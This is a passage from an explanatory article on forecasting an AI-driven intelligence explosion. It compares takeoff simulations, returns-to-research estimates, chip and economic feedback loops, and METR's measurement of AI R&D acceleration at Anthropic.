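Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, long before software reaches its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that r drops by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, their central estimate, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. The next table shows how much software improves before the acceleration ends.

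| Starting r | Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 orders away | 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10-fold | 70-fold | 460-fold |
| 1.5 | 100-fold | 4,600-fold | 220,000-fold |
| 2 | 1,000-fold | 320,000-fold | 100-million-fold |

In every case shown, progress accelerates at first, and the ceiling determines only how long that lasts.

The steady decline in r is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be wrong in either direction. If the ceiling were 11 orders of magnitude away and r stayed at 1.2 until software was within one order of magnitude of it, progress would keep accelerating through a ten-billion-fold gain instead of a 70-fold one. The way r declines can therefore matter more than the height of the ceiling, and there is even less evidence about the decline than about the ceiling.

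A measured r above 1 doesn't show how long the acceleration will last. Ord argues that inferring this from measurements over a limited range requires strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He recommends also tracking how r changes over time, and how quickly and how far companies can shorten the generation time.

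## Run the whole loop in a takeoff model

A takeoff model puts the earlier quantities into one simulation. The modeller chooses a starting pace for automated research, the returns to that research and a rule for how the returns fall, then works out how long each doubling of AI software takes. Since every input is uncertain, modellers usually run the simulation many times with random inputs and report how often each outcome occurs. The results depend heavily on which feedback loops the model includes. Some include only software, while others also let AI speed up chip research or let economic growth pay for more chips.

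### Software alone

In Forethought's simulation, Davidson and Houlden start the clock when a company fully automates its AI research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace every human researcher, so research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. The simulation repeats one step:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

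This model uses the labour-only r, which already allows for the fixed supply of experiments. It also uses p, which is λ times labour's share of research effort. When AI labour doubles, the pace of progress doubles p times. Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, set so that r reaches zero at the limits of software.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
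| Labour-only r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years do in 18%. For four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out progress thirty times as fast unless researchers find a radically different way of building AI.

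The results are in years of overall progress at the 2020–2024 pace, when chips and software each contributed about half. Because the simulation holds chips fixed, three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress. Reading the results as years of software progress would therefore understate the explosion by half.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump. This estimate comes directly from the range they chose for r. They treat every doubling of r between 0.4 and 3.6 as equally likely, and 58% of that range, measured in doublings, lies above 1. A forecaster with the same median but more confidence in it would give higher odds of acceleration, even without new evidence that r is high.

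### What the typical run looks like

The median inputs produce a less dramatic result than "explosion" suggests. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting smarter models as equivalent to extra copies. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Eleven years of overall progress amount to 88 doublings of software, but r falls from 1.2 to 1 after about 15 of them. By then the pace is only about a third faster than at the start, and it slows from there.

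The next table shows how many years of overall progress come from software in the first year after automation. It uses the same equation with other starting values, with p at 0.3 and the limits 11 years away.

| Labour-only r at the start | Initial speed-up 2 | Initial speed-up 8 | Initial speed-up 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 2.4 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

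At the median, software makes 4.4 years of progress in the first year. If the pace had stayed eight times as fast, it would have made 4 years. Nearly all of the compression therefore comes from the one-time speed-up, and the acceleration that most of the debate is about adds little. Acceleration contributes more than the speed-up only when r starts high. With an r of 2.4 and an eightfold speed-up, more than nine of the ten years of progress arrive in the first four months, after which software reaches its limits.

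In the mildest case in the table, progress is slower than it is today. Automation doubles the pace of software research, but the company has stopped adding chips, and r is too low to sustain the speedup.

### How large the initial jump would be

Because the initial speed-up matters so much, the evidence for it deserves as much attention as the evidence for r. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated how much 900 times as much labour would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a typical value of 5-fold, which corresponds to 10-fold for software. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the typical total corresponded to 28-fold.

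Davidson and Houlden also calculate the jump in the pace of progress, using λ = 0.6 and equal weights for labour and computing power. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8-fold. Making them think 30 times faster speeds it up by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5-fold. The exponent is larger for speed because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Together, these gains speed up progress about 15-fold. They settle on a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

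All of this assumes that σ, the ease with which thinking can replace experiments, is 1. If σ were 0.71, the figure from manufacturing, and the two inputs started with equal weight, even unlimited labour would raise research effort only 5.7-fold. With λ at 0.6, progress would speed up at most 2.8-fold, which rules out nearly nine tenths of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up. A forecaster who accepts the bottleneck argument should therefore lower both the initial speed-up and r.

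### Where the median r comes from

Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, doublings of efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Post-training and better scaffolds add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
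| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Earlier progress uses up some of the easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment has a reason, but changing any of the larger ones moves the result across 1. Without the doubling for smarter AI, the chain ends at about 0.6. The correction for experiments is also mild, removing only a quarter of r. Weights based on OpenAI's spending put two thirds on computing power, which suggests removing two thirds of r instead, and the chain then ends at about 0.5.

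Davidson and Houlden defend the mild correction by arguing that companies haven't been able to run more near-frontier experiments, so growth in chips may explain less of the past progress than it appears to. If they are right, a shortage of these experiments could also limit the initial jump.

Starting from language models makes less difference. If their efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, r starts at 2.1. That growth already includes post-training, so the forecaster skips the post-training adjustment, and r again ends at 1.2.

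### Two variations on the simulation

Adding the need to retrain models hardly changes Davidson and Houlden's odds. Companies shorten training runs as progress speeds up but let them lengthen again as it slows, so retraining dampens both accelerations and slowdowns. The chance of making three years of progress in one year stays at 57%, and the chance of making ten years of progress in one year is 19%.

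A gradual start matters more. The main simulation jumps from today's research to full automation, so it leaves out the progress made while research is partly automated. A variant includes this period, with AI's contribution growing over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year is similar, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Part of the increase comes from different inputs, because Davidson and Houlden start this variant further from the limits and use a median r of 1.7.

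### Models that begin before full automation

Older models were built to predict both when automation would arrive and what would follow. Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 divides software and chip research into many tasks. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to do 20% of them and how much to do them all. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, which brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that this model, with Davidson's original inputs, put human-level AI in 2040. Both computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating the inputs without changing the model's structure moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

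The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, also models automation as gradual, with three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher at research taste (choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without people. The feedback comes mostly from research taste, rather than from efficiency as in Davidson and Houlden's model, because extra coding labour adds less and less once a company runs short of computing power for experiments.

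Better taste compensates for that shortage by making each experiment more useful. In the fastest runs, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". It requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is the condition λ > β with a different source of research effort.

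*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts the ratio between the best and the median researcher's taste at about 4. It defines a superintelligent researcher as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If each of those two further steps also multiplied the value of an experiment by 4, such a researcher would get 64 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher. If one experiment in twenty succeeds, perfect foresight would give only a 20-fold gain, so the rest would have to come from more informative experiments or bigger improvements, and neither is certain to keep growing.

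In the December 2025 version, Eli Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production. By August 2026 the group had added each new model's training run to the simulation, which slowed takeoff somewhat. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs to allow for unforeseen delays.

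### How the latest version reached 2027

Small changes to the inputs can move the starting date by a year. Lifland and colleagues offer a simpler calculation alongside the full model. They measure how much AI speeds up coding, subtract 1, and assume that this excess doubles at regular intervals. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI made coders twice as fast in August 2026, the excess doubled every five months, and full automation of coding required a 20-fold speed-up. The excess then had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May 2028. If coders were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the excess doubled every three and a half months, full automation would be nine months away.

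The forecasts have moved a lot. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, citing faster progress on coding tasks as the main reason. The December 2025 version had predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, mostly because of changes to the modelling rather than new evidence.

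In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. When they kept only the model runs that matched this estimate, the median date for an AI as good at research as the best people became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

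The update is large because the evidence surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's inputs had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that the model's structure is right and its inputs were wrong. But a result this unlikely is also evidence against the structure, and they reached no firm conclusion about where the model had failed. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the remaining runs accelerated more gradually than most of those they had kept before.

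A simpler model can predict enormous change even without superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight. In its median run, AI automates more than 99% of AI research in late 2032 at early 2026 rates of progress. Most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. The model's simplicity makes its forecast easier to check, but the forecast relies on computing power continuing to grow at its recent rate.

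### Adding chips and money

Software is only one of the loops through which AI can improve AI. Automated researchers can also design better chips, and AI that makes the economy more productive increases the money available for chips and research. Davidson and colleagues combine all these loops in their 2026 growth model.

A simplified version of their condition for explosive growth needs only one new quantity, f, the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI does a fraction f of the research on a technology, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research effort by f percent, and the technology improves by f · r percent in the long run. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of AI labour, so their contributions add up. Growth accelerates if a 1% rise in AI labour leads, by all routes, to a further rise of more than 1%:

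f_software · r_software + f_chips · r_chips + economic loops > 1

If r is 1 for software and 5 for chips, automating a share f of research on both gives 6f, which exceeds 1 when f is above 17%. If only chip research is automated, the threshold is 20%.

When AI does a share f of all tasks in the economy, two economic loops also contribute. AI labour increases output directly, and it improves the technology used to produce everything else. Suppose ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, earns a third of income and labour earns the other two thirds. When AI labour raises output, people invest part of the gain in more capital, which raises output again, making the full effect 1.5 times the initial one. The direct loop therefore adds ⅔ · f · 1.5, which is f. General technology, with an r of 0.32, adds 0.32 · f · 1.5, or about 0.5f. These two loops bring the total to 7.5f, which exceeds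 1 when f is a little over 13%.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of the returns | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole economy, including all research | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 5 | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 | 100% |

Software alone has an r of 1, which is exactly the threshold. Full automation then keeps progress at a steady exponential rate, and any contribution from elsewhere makes it accelerate. Davidson and colleagues simulated a company that fully automates software research while AI does 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reached infinity within six years. Under the simplified condition, software contributes 1 and everything else contributes 5% of 6.5, or about 0.3, for a total of 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1.

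How much the shortage of experiments slows software research can determine whether software alone is enough for an explosion, but it makes only a small difference to a forecast that includes chips. Suppose computing power has two thirds of the weight in software research and r is 0.96, as OpenAI's spending implied. With fixed chips, the software loop has a strength of 0.32. If chips also improve, they supply more experiments as well as more AI labour, and the strength of the software term rises to about 0.59. Adding 0.3 from 5% automation elsewhere gives about 0.9, just short of the threshold. About 6.5% automation elsewhere would reach it.

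### How fast growth accelerates past the threshold

Crossing one of the low thresholds means that growth eventually accelerates, but an explosion may not follow soon after AI takes over a fifth of chip research. Suppose AI does 22% of chip research, human effort stays fixed, and chip performance initially doubles every two years. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, each doubling raises the growth rate by only about 1.4%, so the growth rate would take about 73 years to double. Forecasting when growth will accelerate requires the full simulation.

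The thresholds also depend heavily on the returns in chip research. An r of 2.5, the estimate from the semiconductor industry's productivity, would double the threshold for chips alone to 40% and raise the threshold for the whole economy to 20%. Chip makers may be close to the limits of current manufacturing methods, so an average over the past fifty years could be too optimistic.

The simplified condition also leaves out the years it can take to build a factory for a new chip. That delay is one reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concentrates on software. The AI Futures Project thinks even a year might be long enough for automated chip research and production to matter. Under both views, the loop through chips could be stronger than the one through software but slower to start.

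### Forethought's odds for each loop

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the hardware side into chip technology and chip production. It gives rough odds, assuming that AI has automated all the relevant work and that regulation and other human decisions don't slow it down.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when added to the loops above |
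|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | about 4, with a downward adjustment for limits | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Their figure for chip technology starts from the historical r of 5. They multiply it by 0.6 to keep only the part due to thinking, double the result because more computing power also makes AI smarter, and then reduce it to about 4 because easy gains run out. The production loop relies on robots that build chip factories and more robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build, so r is already 1 before the robots improve.

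The odds for the combined loops are lower than they would be if the loops succeeded or failed independently. The chance that at least one accelerates would then be 82% for the first two loops and 96% for all three. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to fail together. For example, if extra intelligence adds little to research, all of them become weaker. Combining loops still raises the odds, because two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can do so together.

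They give acceleration from chip technology only a 65% chance, even though an r of 4 would seem to make it almost certain, because they have little trust in extrapolating from past chips to fully automated chip research. These odds are judgements informed by a formula, so a forecaster should not treat them as simulation output.

### The models compared

| Model | What feeds back | What stays fixed or follows a trend | Assumed returns | Result |
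|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model, 2023 | AI's growing share of software and chip research | The effective compute needed for full automation | Ideas get harder to find in both fields | Human-level AI in 2040, or late 2020s to early 2030s with updated inputs |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Software | Chips | Labour-only r of 0.4–3.6, median 1.2, falling to zero | 57% chance of three years' progress in one, 18% chance of ten |
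| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Coding and research taste | Growth of the chip supply, with no speed-up from AI | Gains in taste set against harder ideas | Best-human research ability likely in 2027 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Software, chips and economic output | Share of tasks automated in each sector | r of 1 for software and 5 for chips | Growth to infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks |

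The dates and probabilities in the last column refer to different things. Davidson and Houlden start from full automation and don't predict when it will arrive. Lifland and colleagues do predict when, assuming companies go as fast as technically possible. The six years in the bottom row aren't comparable with the 2027 forecast, because the six years run from a starting point that has not yet occurred and end at infinity, a much more extreme milestone than matching the best researchers.

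### Why forecasters still disagree

Ege Erdil, who led the study of chess programs and now works at Google DeepMind, gives much lower odds of a near-term intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

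Erdil accepts that AI will help to improve AI, but thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that the loop can run for many orders of magnitude on fixed chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. If it can't, progress depends on adding chips and data, which takes longer, so a median of 2040 is compatible with rapid improvement before then.

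This is closer to Davidson and Houlden's results than it sounds. In their simulation, ten years of progress fit into four months in 12% of runs and into a year in 18%, so the explosion Erdil describes has odds somewhere between those figures even after full automation. Erdil's estimate is 10–20% over the next three years, which also has to allow for the chance that full automation doesn't arrive in time. The sharper disagreement is with Kokotajlo, who expects a large acceleration soon after automation and expects AI to overcome weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data, as research speeds up.

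Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, had recently moved towards Kokotajlo's position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He bases this mainly on AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and on the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Erdil and Patel therefore disagree about how well success in those fields carries over to AI research.

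The AI Futures Project lists energy, investment and chip production among the things that could soon slow the growth of computing power. It also extrapolates the recent trend in AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025. If that revenue kept growing about fourfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Growth would therefore have to slow before then unless AI took over much of the economy in six years.

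A slowdown in spending would delay automation in any model where AI needs more computing power to take over the remaining tasks. It wouldn't affect Davidson and Houlden's results for the period after automation, because they already hold chips fixed. It could weaken the economic loop in the growth model, where higher output pays for more chips and research. Someone who expects investors to stop funding larger data centres should therefore expect full automation later, but that alone is no reason to lower r.

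Economists' doubts are mostly about two other assumptions. One is that abundant labour can make up for a shortage elsewhere. The simple versions of these models allow this, but the weak-link argument contradicts it. Davidson and colleagues, who also use an economic model, find that fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, so the disagreement becomes about the pace of automation, which companies can measure.

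The other doubt is about how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Naam expects this effect to be several times too weak to sustain an intelligence explosion, which corresponds to a low r in Davidson and Houlden's table. Smith questions whether the AI safety debate should centre on an intelligence explosion. METR's simpler model gives some reason to ask this, because its runs end with hundreds or thousands of times as much research even without superhuman taste.

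### Returns that stay constant for too long

The most serious error in this kind of modelling is to measure r over a few doublings and apply it to dozens. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The calculation is correct for a constant r. But if λ is 1, a tenfold speedup requires software to improve about 130-fold when r is 1.9, and a millionfold when r is 1.2. No one has measured r over anything close to a millionfold improvement.

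Davidson and Houlden avoid this error by letting r decline, and their lower value of p also slows the acceleration. With p at 0.3 and r constant at 1.2, software would have to double 66 times, instead of 20, before the pace rose tenfold. In their simulation, r is below 1 after the first 15 doublings. Of two models with the same r of 1.2, one can therefore produce something like an explosion while the other does not.

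A related mistake is to correct for the same bottleneck twice. Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed chips, so multiplying it by labour's share again would give 0.6 and change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. The opposite mistake is to put an uncorrected r, such as the 1.4 for computer vision, into their equation, which requires a corrected one. Anyone who runs one of these models with their own numbers should check which corrections its inputs already include, then vary the initial speed-up, r and its rate of decline separately to see which affects the result most.

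## Check the forecasts against progress at AI companies

AI companies have now used their own models in research for long enough that forecasters can compare their predictions with what happened. But a speed-up alone doesn't show that r exceeds 1. The companies were also hiring people and buying chips while their AI labour grew, and progress can accelerate for years despite weak returns if inputs start growing faster.

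Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5, and research effort has been tripling each year. If effort starts growing tenfold a year instead, A grows about 1.6 times as fast after one year and about twice as fast eventually. Progress at the company would accelerate substantially even though r is far below the threshold.

A fair test has to separate the feedback loop from the outside inputs. Comparing Jones's equation at two dates gives:

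pace now / pace before = (rise in effort)^λ / (rise in A)^β

Both rises are multiples, so a doubling counts as 2. The rise in effort is the part from people and chips multiplied by the part from AI labour. Dividing out people and chips leaves the loop on its own:

net feedback = (pace now / pace before) / (rise in effort from people and chips)^λ

If net feedback is above 1, the extra AI labour outweighed the extra difficulty, and progress would have sped up even with the same staff and chips. If λ is 1, and a company's pace of progress doubled while added staff and chips tripled its effort, net feedback is 0.67. The company then got faster only because of those additions.

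### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

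The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published similar figures earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that if the trend breaks at the model Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. A gain that takes a year at the new rate would have taken about 22 months at the old one.

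Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, the most important input for calculating r. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

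Anthropic was a little more cautious in public, writing in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, from which METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate on that indicator, but only by 0.03, which is much smaller than the indicator's uncertainty.

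### Is the speed-up real?

The estimate of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changes the analysis. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

What each index tests may also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the high end. If so, Anthropic's index measures skills that are closer to research work, but that Anthropic has also worked especially hard to improve.

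A single jump could also look like a change of slope. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and no change in the trend, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. That would still be a real acceleration, but by less than a factor of 1.9.

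A more damaging alternative is that Anthropic's speedup may be a delayed gain from training models to reason, which OpenAI got a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's scores rose about linearly until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled, and they have risen about linearly since. So each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the industry's frontier speeding up twice.

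Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump, makes this plausible. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But nostalgebraist's argument depends on sparse data, and similar-looking curves can have different causes. The argument is most useful for its prediction that Anthropic should stay on a straight line at the new slope if the cause is a delayed gain from reasoning training. A strengthening feedback loop should instead make the line bend upwards again.

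The measured speed-up was still larger than many informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and the result also surprised the AI Futures Project. This counts against forecasts of slow automation, however strong the loop turns out to be in the long run.

### How much of it comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training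 without people, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them have risen quickly. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, some answers were as high as 12-fold, but METR gave them little weight because the respondents hadn't thought about their answers for long. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer instead, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

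Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but disputes the 80%. When researchers can write and test ideas faster, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Some of the resulting progress then belongs to the chips. Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

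If AI makes labour K times as productive, and compute costs the same per unit however much the company uses, the best response is to multiply R&D compute by K as well. With K = 4, the extra labour raises progress 2.1-fold and the extra compute raises it 1.9-fold, so together they raise it fourfold. Measured in doublings, labour contributes 55% of the gain. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

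METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a record of what the company did. Chips were scarce in 2026, and a company that wants more chips for experiments may have to divert them from serving paying customers. If Anthropic had multiplied R&D compute by only the square root of K, AI's share would be 57%.

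Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made them more useful, then AI caused the purchase, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli's way of counting is right for a software-only explosion, because the company's stock of chips is then fixed.

### From a doubled pace to the strength of the loop

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubled pace how much AI must be helping researchers.

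Capabilities depend on software and training compute. If each supplied half of past progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and experiments grow no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or fourfold to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra allows for this by raising the estimate to about tenfold, close to the highest staff answers.

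That last allowance may be too small. Suppose A used to triple each year and β and λ are both 1. After six months at twice the old software pace, A is 1.7 times as high as it would have been, so discoveries are 1.7 times as hard to make. Labour then has to be 12 times its old-trend level, which matches Cotra's figure. After six months at three times the old pace, A is three times as high as it would have been, and labour has to be 81 times its old-trend level.

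Few people would believe that Anthropic's researchers get 81 times as much done, so a threefold software speed-up is hard to reconcile with an r of 1. Either the speed-up was smaller, or the difficulty of discoveries rises more slowly than β = 1 implies, or, as Tadepalli suspects, experiments grew faster than usual.

Cotra's main conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This depends heavily on the acceleration compounding. On the same assumptions, just to keep software progress at twice its old pace, AI's help must multiply ninefold every year, and three times the old pace requires an 81-fold rise each year. With β at 0.5, the requirements fall to threefold and ninefold. For the acceleration to compound, AI's help must grow even faster than this for as long as the acceleration lasts.

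The net feedback formula gives a rough answer without estimating AI's help. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing about fourfold a year. If staff doubled, chips for research grew fourfold, and the two have equal weight, people and chips together multiplied effort by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The last column repeats the calculation with chips growing tenfold, as they might have if Anthropic had bought extra chips in response to AI's help. The table sets λ at 1 and assumes that software supplied half of past progress.

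| Overall speed-up | Implied software speed-up | Net feedback, chips up 4-fold | Net feedback, chips up 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

METR's central estimate is at the threshold, where AI labour just cancels the growing difficulty of research. With no help from AI and a steady pace, the same formula would have given 0.35, so the loop has become much stronger. Whether it now sustains itself depends on how many chips went into experiments, which is not public. A smaller λ would raise all the results. At λ = 0.6, the central estimate gives 1.5 with fourfold growth in chips and 1.1 with tenfold growth.

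The table probably overstates the loop's strength in one respect. The calculation credits the AI researchers' labour entirely to AI, but Anthropic also needed new chips to run them. With a fixed stock of chips, the workforce would have grown more slowly.

One year's result also doesn't show what will happen next. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also concerns a company that is free to keep adding chips, so it provides little evidence either way about what software could do without more chips.

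### AI labour has grown from almost nothing

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding work rose 100-fold in six months, which seems to show an input growing far faster than any in these calculations. If research labour had really grown 100-fold in that time, with no comparable jump in progress, r would be close to zero.

But a small input can grow quickly while the total barely grows. If AI did 0.1% as much work as people at the start and 10% as much at the end, total research labour rose by only about 10%. If it went from 1% to 100%, the total roughly doubled. A share of compute can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI's must have started at 1% or less, and it can't rise 100-fold again. Compute is also a poor measure of work done, because an agent can use a lot of it on attempts that fail. Putting OpenAI's figure straight into the denominator of r will make the estimate far too low,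 while ignoring AI labour will make it too high.

Measures of what the agents accomplish are more useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's time horizons. Naam uses the best models' ECI scores to extrapolate their time horizon at an 80% success rate, and gets 26.7 hours for September 2026. For real work inside the companies, the central estimates at the same success rate are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which comes from the documentation for its model Gemini 4 Argon.

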